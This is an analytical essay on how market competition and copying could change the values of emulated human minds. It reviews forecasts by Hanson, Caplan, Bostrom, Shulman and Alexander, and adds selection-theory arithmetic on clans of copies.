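# How far and how fast market selection could change the values of emulated minds

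## Emulated workers and what selection among them requires

An emulation is a software model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to think and work as that person would. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, model how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the whole network on a computer. No human emulation exists, but futurists and a few economists have discussed the idea for decades, largely because software is so easy to copy that a firm could hire one good emulated lawyer and soon have a million.

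Employers would copy some minds more than others. If the minds they copy most differ from the rest in their values (preferences, desires and moral convictions of every sort), the emulated population's values will drift away from those of the humans it started with. Several writers expect competition to continue until only profitable values are left. Whether it could get that far depends on how much variety there is to select from, how strong the selection is, and how many times it can be repeated.

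Most discussion starts from the work of Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who calls emulations "ems". Hanson compared brain emulation to moving an old program onto a new computer in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with Horgan. A programmer can study the program, guess how it works and write a new version. Or she can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program without learning how it works. Brain emulation is like the second method. An emulation would therefore keep everything that was in the person, including desires that serve no purpose in its new life, because nobody would know how to remove them.

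An emulation also has to work for the same reasons as the original. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes as well as its outward behaviour. They contrast this with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the language model would probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would remember or report that it did not.

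In this report, a template is a scanned human from whom many emulations descend, and a clan is all the copies that descend from one template.

### Why copying could push wages down

Hanson made the argument about wages in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), before the book that made it well known. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer who does not care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on a contract lawyer's wage. The copy needs no money to start, since it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

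An emulated contract lawyer has reason to agree to more copies of herself as long as the wage stays above the lowest she would accept. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage a little, until it reaches her minimum and the copying stops. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, many of the earlier ones have lost their jobs, and a large share of the profession consists of her copies. The wage falls even if only a few people agree to be copied and everyone else refuses, as long as there are enough of them that they can't conspire to keep their wages up.

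How low can it go? Hanson gave io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* a formula in words, which comes to this in symbols:

w = h + T/n + p

Here w is the wage, h the cost of renting and running the hardware, T the cost of training one emulation for the job, n the number of trained copies, and p the extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete for that kind of work. As a made-up example, suppose training a lawyer costs $200,000 and each copy works 2,000 hours. With ten copies, training adds $10 to the hourly wage. With a million copies, it adds a hundredth of a cent, and the wage is close to the hardware cost.

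This need not happen at once. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which uses a growth model of machine intelligence in general, finds that human wages rise at first as computers improve, because machines make the remaining human jobs more productive. Wages can fall later, once machines take over most of the jobs. The argument also depends on assumptions about behaviour and law. In a passage from his book reprinted by Econlib, Hanson assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new openings, and that they have not organized to avoid competing with each other. A government could also set a minimum wage, but Hanson says in the io9 interview that such a place would lose ground to its rivals and that employers would be tempted to run hidden copies.

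Today an unusually able worker earns a higher salary. Among emulations, most of that premium would disappear because the ablest mind could be made as plentiful as any other, and greater ability would lead to more copies instead. The lawyer example also involves selection on values, since two equally skilled lawyers can differ in the lowest wage they will accept, and the one who asks for less is the one who gets copied.

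### Hanson's baseline

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, puts figures on the scenario. He expects that by the time 1,000 humans have become templates, and 1,000 useful "tweaks" to their minds are available, almost all wages will have fallen to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and its supporting utilities. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. (A tweak, or edit, is a deliberate change to an emulated brain by someone who does not understand that brain in detail.)

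Of the two figures of a thousand that refer to people, one is the number of scans needed to make the labour market competitive, and the other is the number of clans that end up with most of the income. The templates for those clans could come from a much larger pool of people who were scanned or considered. Hanson treats neither figure as firm. He told Horgan that most emulations would descend from a few hundred humans, and said much the same on The Jim Rutt Show, where he compared those few hundred with the ten billion or so people available for scanning. In 1994 he thought that if scanning was expensive, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every job. His estimates therefore range from dozens of people to about a thousand. Even a thousand is a small number to represent the variety of human values, though whoever picks them from billions could look for unusual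 people.

Edits add to the variety. A thousand templates, each given one of a thousand possible edits, make a million possible minds. Combinations of edits would make far more, though nobody knows how many of those would work. In the 1994 paper Hanson pictured, but did not advocate, crude techniques such as psychoactive drugs or even torture, together with the ability to rerun an experiment from an identical starting point. Reruns make crude methods worth worrying about because a developer could try an alteration on a copy, measure the copy's work, discard the failures and keep anything that helped, without knowing why it helped. Hanson suspected at the time that ordinary human variety would meet the demand anyway.

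In the baseline, Hanson assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to reorganize them usefully beyond this limited set of edits. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange, defends the assumption by comparing the brain to decades-old financial software that survives only as object code, which machines can run but people can hardly read. Even with dozens of such programs, a programmer would find it very hard to extract one clean, general financial system. His correspondent Rafal Smigrodzki replied that brains are modular. He argued that a few hundred electrodes and some signal processing can already bypass large parts of the nervous system and move a limb, and that the builders of emulations would have access to every cell. Hanson thought this one fact did not show that brains are any more modular than ordinary software.

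This disagreement matters because the supply of human originals limits the available values only if edits stay crude. If engineers could rebuild a mind's motives to order, the number of originals would hardly matter, because the available values would be whatever the engineers could write.

Hanson also assumed in 2016 that other kinds of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. That assumption looks much harder to believe now. Whether or not it holds, we can ask what selection would do to copied minds if there were demand for their work.

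### What selection needs

Selection changes a population when its members vary, copies inherit the variation faithfully, and some variants leave more copies than others. This can happen even if nobody wants the result. Hanson's *Introduction* to the book argues that humans who hope to choose their own future do not stop evolutionary pressure by personally defying it, because those who do not defy it still leave more descendants.

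Emulations would meet the inheritance condition better than any animal does. A new copy starts with the same memories, skills and personality as the mind it came from, and diverges only afterwards. A human child gets half its genes from each parent and then picks up many of its values elsewhere. Variation among emulations is scarcer than inheritance. It comes from differences between templates, from edits, and from differences that build up among copies as they live.

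Some emulations are copied more than others because employers order more of the workers who produce most for their cost, and investors lend to the minds most likely to repay. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that investors with foresight would speed up this selection by seeking out capable people with extreme or pliable values before the market had tested them. An emulation's own attitude to copying also matters. Emulations that are reluctant to copy themselves lose out to others, and so eventually do those that copy themselves wildly for company, because their numbers grow for a while but the copies don't earn enough to support themselves.

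A selection round is one cycle in which some minds gain copies relative to others because of what they produce. The selection advantage, s, is the proportion by which one type's numbers grow relative to another's in a round. If s is 0.01, the ratio between the two types grows by 1% each round, so two clans that start at equal size reach a ratio of two to one after about 70 rounds. Hanson expects the whole era to last only a year or two by the calendar, though minds running at high speed would experience it as far longer.

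Selection is not the only thing that moves the shares. Drift is change that comes from chance. Two clans offer the same work at the same price, the buyer tosses a coin, and the winner makes ten thousand copies. Nothing about the winner's values earned that. (Hanson uses "cultural drift" for something else, a change in shared norms that selection does not direct.)

A founder effect occurs when chance traits of a small starting group persist in its descendants. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to come from people at the peak of their careers. The first clans would then all descend from accomplished people who could accept having their brains destroyed, and that unusual attitude might persist among billions of copies whether or not it helped them do their jobs.

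Linkage means that traits are inherited together. If the best tax accountant is also devout, a firm that wants her skill gets a devout workforce, because it can only copy her whole. Sexual reproduction recombines traits every generation, which lets selection act on them more separately. Copying doesn't recombine them, so her devotion and her accounting skill will become more or less common together until someone can edit out the devotion without damaging the skill.

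A trait is under relaxed selection when it no longer helps its bearer. For example, the ability to smell spoiled food protects humans, but it does nothing for an emulation in virtual reality who never has to eat, and a clan without it would lose no contracts. Competition no longer preserves the trait, though it may not disappear.

Slack is inefficiency that competition does not eliminate in the time available. A clan that stops for ten minutes' prayer in a twelve-hour working day loses about 1.4 per cent of its hours, but the prayers continue if customers never notice or rivals need years to undercut the clan. Hanson thinks rich societies today have a lot of slack, because wealth protects people from their mistakes, and that emulations would have much less. Still, if an emulation's wage were four times the cost of its hardware, three quarters of the wage would be left for other things, and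 Hanson's baseline does not specify how much of that remainder competition would eventually eliminate.

Selection equilibrium is the state in which no available type could still gain share. Suppose five clans can do a certain job and the most productive already does all of it. Their shares of that job won't change until a sixth template or a new edit becomes available. The winner is only the best of the five, and might be far less productive than other minds that could exist.

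### How a population's values can change

Suppose a firm has 1,000 emulated workers. Six hundred are copies of a woman who loves long holidays, and 400 are copies of a man who would rather work. The firm could run fewer copies of the woman and more of the man, until it has 300 of her and 700 of him, without changing what any individual worker wants. Or a developer could find an edit that dulls the wish for holidays, apply it to the woman's emulation, and make all later copies from the edited version. Or the 600 could lose their taste for holidays after years in an office where nobody takes them.

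Unequal copying and editing act directly on the stock of saved minds from which the firm makes new copies, while experience and culture do not. If the firm makes its next worker from the original scan, that worker will still want a long holiday, however much experience and culture have changed the veterans.

Much of what Hanson foresees would keep workers' experiences from being passed on to later copies. Most emulations at any moment would be "spurs", copies that do a task of perhaps a few hours and then end or retire. Emulations could afford to save an archive copy every five subjective minutes, and a worker who became depressed or lovesick might revert to an earlier version.

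Training is the one large exception to the rule that an emulation's experience ends with it. Hanson expects employers to train one emulation and then copy the trained mind many times, so every copy inherits whatever else the training changed. He also expects them to want trainees whose productivity varies widely and workers whose productivity hardly varies, which makes sense if the aim is to train many copies differently and keep the best. A trained mind that becomes a source of copies is a new variant, much as an edited mind is, except that experience produced the change. Experience changes the stock of minds only when somebody chooses to copy the person who had it.

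The role of culture is less clear. In 1994 Hanson argued that reliable copying would leave ideas passed between people less room to alter the course of selection. In a later essay, *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he expects digital minds to take their key norms and values from the culture around them, as humans do. He expects selection between their cultures to be much stronger than between human cultures today, but sees no reason for norms within each culture to drift at a very different rate than they do now. These views can both be right. A clan's basic temperament might stay fixed for thousands of years while its manners, loyalties and ideas of success changed with every office it worked in. But an observer who saw emulations behaving differently from their templates could not tell from that alone whether the stock of minds had changed or only their culture. Placing a fresh copy of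 the old scan in the same office would help to settle this.

Market selection among emulations cannot be tested directly yet. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has recorded a whole brain at the level of single cells and single spikes in any organism, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project whose scientists still plan to spend five years collecting data. Nobody has observed a round of selection among emulations or measured the selection coefficient, s, for any human value in such a market. The evidence has to come from systems that each resemble one part of the process. Population genetics can predict how fast a type spreads once its advantage is known. Breeding experiments show what happens when a small founding stock runs out of useful variation, though animals reshuffle their genes and emulations would not.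 Studies of human workers can suggest which values go with output, though human workers sleep, age and can resign. Drugs and brain injuries are the closest available parallel to crude edits of an emulation, and market data give some idea of how long a costly preference can survive among competing firms.

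## What forecasters have argued about competition and emulated minds' values

In his 1994 paper, Hanson expected the values of emulated minds to change in two stages. In the first, employers mostly copy the few workers who will accept the lowest wage per unit of work, and the values of those few soon become the most common. This stage only selects among the people who were there at the start, so it can't move values beyond those of the most extreme among them. In the second, Hanson thought, values could change only as fast as minds drift with age or adjust to harsh circumstances.

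Hanson expected that after many generations of copying, the survivors would be those who get the best long-term financial return on their spending, including spending on new copies, skills and leisure. They would give up "frills" that don't pay for themselves, but could keep leisure that improved their work by more than it cost. They would also come to see the end of a short-lived copy much as we see being too drunk to remember a party. Hanson thought the wish for children might be the hardest to change, though children would be a poor investment when a firm can copy trained adults.

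Other forecasters mostly accept the direction in which values would move but disagree about how far and how fast. Anders Sandberg (2016), in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, suggests looking for the smallest changes to Hanson's assumptions that would radically change the outcome. Some forecasts about values depend only on selecting among existing people, while others depend on engineers being able to take minds apart.

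### Choosing whom to scan

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks most of the change would happen when employers choose which humans to copy, before any emulation starts work. In his Econlib review of Hanson's book, he accepts that emulations would behave much like the humans they came from and that only a tiny, hand-picked group of humans would be copied. He then asks why employers wouldn't pick "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. If such people exist and employers can find them, most emulations would be copies of them, and we could learn little about emulations from ordinary human life. In a shorter follow-up at Econlib (2016), he calls it silly to talk about emulations' love lives and religion, because employers would have picked such robot-like people.

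In Caplan's argument, employers choose their workers once, at the start, so the argument doesn't depend on editing minds or on repeated rounds of selection. It doesn't depend on fierce competition either, since even a highly profitable employer would prefer a worker who never complains. But it does require a supply of people who are both very docile and extremely good at their jobs. Suppose one person in a million has enough ability, one in ten thousand has the right temperament, and the two are unrelated. Of eight billion people, 8,000 would have the ability, and we should expect fewer than one of those to have the temperament as well. Employers would then have to settle for less ability or less docility.

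In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that workers have already varied a great deal in how hard they work and how much they submit. From about 1820 to 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours a week at their jobs. Workers in rich countries today accept more open ranking and domination at work than most foragers or farmers would have. Yet we still understand all these people by analogy with ourselves. Hanson expects emulations to be somewhat more submissive and more devoted to work than we are, but he finds extreme submissiveness and devotion implausible. He thinks the best comparison is with the few hundred most productive people in the world, who aren't motivated by threats of pain.

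The figures on hours support Hanson on one point, that employers could get a very long day from emulations without using robot-like templates. He expects emulations to work perhaps twelve hours a day, or 72 hours in a six-day week, which is in the middle of the nineteenth-century range. Ordinary men worked those hours without having been selected from billions for their love of work. But the figures show what people will put up with when they are poor, whereas Caplan asked what kind of person an employer would choose if she could have almost anyone.

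Poverty might also change values without any selection. Hanson's *Introduction* reports that people in poor nations put more weight on conformity, religion, marriage and hard work, while people in rich nations put more on leisure, tolerance and self-direction. He expects emulations on near-subsistence wages to move back towards the values of poor farming societies. This change could reverse if wages rose, but the choice of which people to emulate would be harder to undo, because those left out would have no copies available to take over.

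Caplan and Hanson broadly agree about emulations' devotion to work but differ about their docility. The *Introduction* describes most emulations as able, focused workaholics who love their jobs, at the level of Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. People who become billionaires or heads of state are not usually humble. Whether selection favours docility depends largely on who controls the copying. If an emulation can refuse to be copied, or take its skills to another firm, ambition helps it to spread. An owner who could run copies without their consent would have more use for obedience. Hanson thinks such slavery is possible but that low wages would remove most of the profit.

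At least a weaker form of Caplan's claim still holds after the reply. The first choice of templates would immediately shift the average towards people who like work, without anyone having to invent anything. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson thinks those few templates would provide all the variation in values and productivity that the new economy needs. If he is right, this first choice might cause the largest single change in values of the whole period.

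### A few who only work

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) starts from the possibility that the first population includes a few people with unusual values. He calls one of his two scenarios "All-Work-And-No-Fun". Humans enjoy jokes, games, art, sex and sport for their own sake because the dispositions behind them helped our ancestors, but those dispositions may not help in future. The most successful way of life could be dull, intense, non-stop work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

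His argument that competition could lead there has roughly these premises:

1. Some people alive now would, as emulations, make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if that helped them make more.
2. Minds that do this increase faster than minds that spend time and money on other things.
3. The copies keep the same disposition.
4. Nobody changes the terms of competition everywhere at once.

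The type therefore grows from a small minority to almost the whole population. Bostrom argues that even error-free copying would not keep out dangerous variants that already exist among people at the start.

Bostrom is right that a few would be enough, given time. If one of a thousand equal-sized clans has a selection advantage of 1% per round over the others, it needs about 700 rounds to match the other 999 combined. With a 10% advantage, it needs a little over 70. Starting from one in a million only doubles the wait, while an advantage a tenth as large makes it about ten times as long. So the size of the advantage matters far more than the number of people who start with it, and Bostrom does not estimate that size. He does say that the long run might arrive soon, because emulations can reproduce so quickly, and that groups that expected to lose might give up their pastimes in advance.

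The first premise is safe to assume about humanity as a whole, but less safe for a few hundred templates chosen for their skill. An average lawyer who badly wants a billion copies of himself gets none. The type of mind that earns the most from its whole way of life is the one that spreads, and a desire for descendants is only one trait that might add to those earnings.

The second premise is the one I would expect an employer to want measured before she scanned anybody.

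If a rested mind earns more than a tired one, minds that care only about multiplying will rest too. Fun would disappear altogether only if every hour of it cost more than it brought in. Strong competition would still limit minds to about as much leisure as pays for itself. Hanson wrote something close to this in 1994.

Bostrom considers whether play and art might survive as ways to advertise a mind's abilities. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow one, and people may joke, dance or write poems partly to show off their minds. He doubts that this would preserve play and art. Much of the display in nature serves sexual selection, but emulations would reproduce without sex. An auditor could also check a mind's abilities directly, much as lenders now look at applicants' bank statements instead of their watches. This would be particularly easy with emulations, since a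 doubtful customer could run one copy for an hour and look at its work.

Competition also acts on what minds do, and a value can go a long time without affecting behavior. A clan that works as hard as it can now so that it can write poetry once its rivals are gone would do as well as a clan that loves only work, until it starts writing. Similarly, an emulation that wants to help strangers has the same reason to earn money as one that wants more copies of itself, and falls behind only when it gives the money away. Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good* (2013) calls the idea of a Darwinian slide into cutthroat competition and vanishing empathy "essentially mistaken". Christiano expects the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

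Even once the clan starts writing poetry, it need not die out. Bostrom distinguishes between types that run out of resources and types that keep their numbers while their share of the total shrinks. A clan with savings or land could survive for a very long time as a shrinking share, though he doubts that it could protect its property forever from much stronger rivals. A clan that lives on wages has no savings or land to fall back on.

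Bostrom thinks a country could tax or ban minds that do nothing but work within its borders, but would then fall behind countries that did not. Only what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could sustain such a policy. His conclusion depends on continued rivalry between states as well as between workers, and on enough time for states without such limits to overtake the others. He says he is describing a possibility, and that we have no strong reason to think it is or isn't the default outcome.

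### Experiments on copies

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) focuses on emulated workers' willingness to be deleted for the sake of a larger group. He calls a group of related emulations with this willingness a superorganism. Human workers get tired, bored and distracted, so their best hour is much better than their average one. An employer could save an emulation at its best, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of less than about an hour, but it would not work with emulations who object to deletion.

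The gain comes all at once and needs no edits, only some templates who would accept the arrangement. Shulman gives reasons to think they exist. A survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman admits that this case concerns a person's successor, whereas a deleted worker would leave behind only copies who share its past. Other templates might think they would die and agree anyway, like soldiers who risk their lives for their country.

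Hanson also expects short-lived copies to do most work, so he and Shulman agree on this change in values, which would take very little market pressure or engineering. They disagree about how much loyalty it involves. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that ordinary contracts would mostly be enough. A mind can agree, before the copy exists, that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its way. He expects some selection for minds that accept such deals peacefully, but much less than it would take to produce devotion to a superorganism.

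Shulman also claims that in a perfectly competitive market even a modest advantage would let one lineage take over. Suppose an hour of hardware costs $1 and an hour of work earns $1. If a new lineage does 10% more work per hour, it keeps making copies until the price of the work has fallen by about 9%. The older workers now earn 91 cents an hour and cannot pay for their hardware, so they stop running altogether instead of declining by a few per cent a round.

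If the wage had been $4, the upper end of Hanson's baseline, the same fall in price would have left the older workers with $3.64 and no immediate problem. Whether they stayed safe would depend on why the wage was so high. If it was high only because nobody had made more copies yet, the new lineage would make them, and the margin would disappear. If it was high because every available worker refused to live on less, or because a large part of it went to repay the cost of training, a 10% advantage might take a long time to have much effect. Shulman's takeover therefore needs near-perfect competition to be sudden, but could happen more slowly without it.

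Shulman's other argument is that a developer could teach thousands or millions of copies of one mind by different methods, test them all, and start the next batch from the best performers. She could test crude edits in the same way. Shulman expects most of these edits to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make them more productive. Each batch is a round of selection, and the developer has to wait for the training to finish but not for customers to choose between finished workers.

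The effect on the mix of clans depends on whether the discoveries work on everybody. Shulman points out that some would suit only the mind they came from, and a lineage with many such improvements would pull steadily ahead of the rest. A general method could instead improve every clan about equally and leave their shares unchanged. Hanson adds that copies who learn different jobs adapt in different ways and may not be easy to merge again, so the single mind that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. That would leave room for several lineages, each with its own values. Within any one range of tasks, though, Hanson too expects the workers to be copies of a single, intensely trained emulation.

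Shulman thinks competition could also force people to adopt alterations that raise output at some risk of madness or a change of values. Any change of values would be a side effect of raising output, a case of linkage, and the argument doesn't imply that it would go in a particular direction. An alteration that improved concentration might also make a mind more pious, less pious, or indifferent to its friends. Many such alterations could leave a population with values very different from those of its templates without ever producing the tireless worker of Bostrom's scenario.

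### Stimulants, sex and the control of reward

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2016), thinks the most important edits would be obvious from the start. Developers could begin by simulating psychiatric drugs at higher doses than any doctor would prescribe, because an emulation has no liver or heart to damage, and they could confine the effect to one small region of the brain. He thinks regulation would be weak, and that if 99% of people found an edit horrifying, firms could copy the 1% who didn't mind.

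Alexander's first example comes from Hanson's book, which says that emulations may suppress their sexuality through edits with effects like castration, perhaps with a switch to turn it back on. Alexander replies that a high enough dose of an existing antidepressant can already suppress sexuality, and that he would expect emulations to make such edits about ten minutes into the new era.

Employers would also have no reason not to keep every emulated mind on a refined stimulant all day, since addiction and damage to health would hardly matter in a mind with no body and a saved backup. Alexander recalls a song by Zack Davis about an emulated contract drafter who begins to wonder about philosophy at work. With stimulants, his employer wouldn't need to dismiss him, because a slightly higher dose would stop the wondering.

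The last example is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres. Alexander thinks wireheading would be worse than slavery for workers if employers controlled it. Combined with the stimulants, it could produce people who never think, or want to think, about anything except their current task.

None of this requires many rounds of market competition, because one edit to the master copy reaches every later copy. Even slow side effects would appear quickly in calendar time. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson takes as typical, a trial that lasts six months for the worker takes less than five hours. Perfect competition isn't necessary either, because an employer would adopt a cheap improvement whether or not her rivals had it.

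But the three edits need different amounts of skill. Suppressing sexual desire is a crude change that drugs already cause as a side effect. A stimulant that sharpens attention without affecting judgement would need much more precision, because it must act only on the right brain centres, and somebody would first have to find out which those are. Controlling reward has the further difficulty that whoever gives the rewards must be able to recognise good work. If she rewards what looks good, the worker will want above all to produce things that look good. Hanson told Caplan that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical labour, and controlling reward might likewise do little for work that calls for initiative.

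In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson mostly objects that Alexander underestimates how useful human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the effect does not seem to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind neglects the current task but may notice a hidden problem or an opportunity. People who do only their immediate tasks often lose out to those who look after their relationships and play office politics, and love and sex help to form relationships. These habits arose because they helped our ancestors to compete, and Hanson concludes that it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to start again from scratch. He adds that Alexander himself, who writes long essays while holding a demanding full-time job, is the sort of person who would be worth copying unchanged in an emulation economy.

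The argument from ancestry shows only that a habit was once useful. The case for breaks is stronger, but employers of emulations could get the benefit of rest while giving little of it. In a scheme Alexander describes in the spirit of Hanson's book, one original spends every day on holiday, and each morning a thousand copies of it go to work, cheerful and refreshed, for twenty-four hours before they end. At any moment 99.9% of the firm's emulations are at work, even though the clan still loves holidays as much as its template did.

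Mind-wandering would be harder to replace in this way, because only the worker doing the job can notice the hidden problem. Office politics is less certain to survive, because it may help a worker win promotion over a colleague without helping the firm. Selection would preserve it if the people who order new copies cannot tell skill at politics from skill at the job, but might not otherwise.

A reader's comment under Hanson's reply argues that there would be a strong incentive to find edits even if they were less drastic than those Alexander supposes. In its example, an edit lets an emulation do the same work with 10% less processing power. Suppose an ordinary worker costs $100 a day to run and the edited one $90. The edited worker could charge $95, pay 5% of that to the researchers as a licence fee, and still cover its costs, while unedited competitors would lose $5 a day at that price.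 The researchers would collect about a twentieth of all wages in the industry until someone found a better edit. As in Shulman's argument, competition would work this fast only if wages were already close to the cost of hardware. The edit also need not change anyone's values, since simulating the same brain cells more efficiently could save just as much as removing a taste for music.

Alexander's full conclusion, that nothing recognizably human would remain, requires many edits, each of which removes something without harming the emulation's work or interfering with the effects of the other edits. One or two crude edits would change emulations noticeably but leave most of the person intact. Hanson expects demand for romance and lasting couples to persist even if some emulations suppress their sexuality. However, he claims only that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive early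 on, and he says he offers no "long term assurances".

### Taking minds apart

In Bostrom's other scenario, the "Mindless Outsourcers", the competing units are parts of minds. Neuroscience improves until engineers can isolate one module of an emulated mind and connect it to modules from others. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they are more profitable. Emulations begin to outsource arithmetic, then the wording of their thoughts, and eventually decisions about their own lives. A mind that insists on doing everything itself loses business to those that outsource. Eventually, a whole human mind may not be the best tool for any work.

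Bostrom himself raises the main objection, that the most efficient unit could still be about the size of a human mind, because a module for mathematics might have to fit the module for language, and both might have to fit the one that makes plans. He sees no compelling reason to be confident of this, since our kind of mind may be best only under the limits of biological neurons.

This forecast depends on fine edits more than any of the others. An emulation in Hanson's baseline can outsource work, as a lawyer today can use a calculator or hire an accountant. That saves her time but not hardware, because her own capacity for arithmetic is still tangled up with the rest of her brain, and somebody has to pay to run all of it. A stripped-down mind becomes cheaper only when engineers can leave out the unused parts. If a module then needed a hundredth of the hardware of a whole brain and did its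 one job equally well, it would win that job within a few rounds, even in a very slack market.

Tom West, a commenter on Caplan's Econlib review, thought engineers would reach that point almost as soon as they had emulations. He suggested they would keep the intellect and remove the self-awareness. Hanson answered that there is no known part of the brain for self-awareness that could be removed while the rest worked normally. West agreed that this is true today, but he could not imagine anyone emulating a whole brain without learning vastly more about how its components work, especially with an endless supply of minds to experiment on.

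In 1994 Hanson allowed that people might eventually learn enough to merge separate copies of minds or to split off "partials". He thought this would end the era he was describing, and he found it particularly hard to predict what would come after. Bostrom's outsourcers belong to that later period. Sandberg suspects that Hanson's era may be short in calendar time before it turns into something more radical, and he does not think anyone yet has good tools for analysing what would follow.

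## Theory: how far selection can go among a few copied minds

A market in whole minds is easier to analyse than a market in parts of minds. Around 1930, biologists worked out what happens when types that reproduce without changing compete, and clans of exact copies fit that mathematics better than most organisms do. The main result is that selection among such types removes the variation it depends on.

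### How selection runs out of differences

Call a clan's fitness, f, the number of copies it will have in the next round for each copy it has now. Let z be any trait we can measure, such as how many days of holiday a year a worker wants. The Price equation gives the change in the population's average z over one round:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average change in z between a mind and its copies

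Here f̄ is the average fitness. If the clans that want more holiday also multiply faster, the covariance is positive and raises the average amount of holiday wanted. The last term is zero when copies are exact, but it would matter if a firm trained its workers before copying them. If the training left every worker wanting two fewer days of holiday, the average would fall by two days, in addition to any change from selection.

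Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives this equation and then puts fitness itself in the place of z. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so for exact copies

change in average fitness = Var(f)/f̄

This is a version of the geneticist R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. A variance can't be negative, so average fitness rises as long as the clans differ in fitness. Harris shows that the average levels off at the highest fitness present at the start.

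Suppose three templates, Ana, Ben and Carla, begin with equal numbers of copies in the same job. Each round, Ana's clan stays the same size, Ben's grows by 10% and Carla's grows by 20%. Ana wants 10 days of holiday a year, Ben wants 40 and Carla wants 25.

| Round | Ana's share | Ben's share | Carla's share | Average fitness | Average holiday wanted (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.100 | 25.0 |
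| 10 | 10% | 27% | 63% | 1.153 | 27.4 |
| 20 | 2% | 15% | 83% | 1.181 | 26.9 |
| 50 | 0.01% | 1% | 99% | 1.199 | 25.2 |

In the first round average fitness rises by 0.006, which is the variance (0.0067) divided by the average (1.1). By round 50 the gain per round is only about 0.0001, because nearly everyone is a copy of Carla. More competition can't raise the average above her fitness.

In the last column, the amount of holiday the average worker wants rises for about eleven rounds, because Ana's clan, which wants the least, is shrinking fastest. It then falls as Carla's clan mainly displaces Ben's. Taste for holidays has no effect on fitness in this example, and the population ends up with Carla's taste, whatever it is. An economist who watched only the first ten rounds might wrongly conclude that the market rewards a love of holidays.

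The table treats each clan's fitness as fixed, but in a real market the wage would fall as Carla's copies multiplied, and every clan would grow more slowly. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) splits the change in average fitness into two terms, the variance in fitness and the average change in individual fitnesses. So variance always produces change, but average fitness may not rise. Fisher may not have meant average fitness anyway, since *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) quotes him denying that he had ever written about it. Changing fitness matters little for the clans, because their shares still change exactly as in the table if a fall in wages slows all of them in the same proportion.

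### The best template is the ceiling

Without edits, the end point depends on how good the best template is. Suppose employers couldn't tell good workers from bad before scanning them, so the templates were a random sample of humanity. If productivity is normally distributed, the best of ten people will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, by the methods in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Each tenfold increase adds less than the last, and scanning a second thousand people would raise the expected best by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

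Employers who could search all of humanity would do much better. In *Boost For Being Best*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson puts the best of ten billion people about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. He uses the spread of human wages as a guide to the spread of productivity, and estimates that this person would be four to five times as productive as the median person at the same task, but only a little over 3% more productive than the second best. Under the same assumptions, the thousandth best would be about three quarters as productive as the best.

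The small gap between the two best clans matters for values, because the best clan only has to beat the second best. Hanson calculates that, even under the strongest competition, the best clan could take about 20 minutes of leisure a day beyond the breaks that make up for lost work time by raising productivity. It could use the same surplus for any other unprofitable taste. If the two best clans kept to an agreement on wages and competed only with the third, he thinks the best could take about 30 extra minutes and the second best about 10.

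Breeders of plants and animals regularly produce offspring that outperform the best of their founding stock. Suppose ten genes affect a cow's milk yield, and the good version of each adds a litre a day. One founder carries the good versions of five of these genes, and its mate carries the good versions of the other five. Each founder's good versions add five litres, but some of their descendants will inherit more than five good versions, and after enough generations of selection a calf can have all ten. A firm that could only copy the founders would never gain more than five litres per animal, however many copies it made.

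*Singular effect of linkage on long term genetic gain in the infinitesimal model* (Tourrette and Martin, 2024) describes the extreme case, an infinite population with infinitely many genes that are inherited independently. If a breeder keeps only individuals exactly two standard deviations above the average, all the parents have the same score, so the variance in the trait drops to zero, as it would among copies. But the parents' equal scores come from different genes, and mating reshuffles those genes and restores half of the original variance. The average therefore rises by two of the original standard deviations in the first generation and by about 1.4 in every generation after that, without limit. After two generations, the average individual is already further above the starting mean than the best of 1,000 random templates would be.

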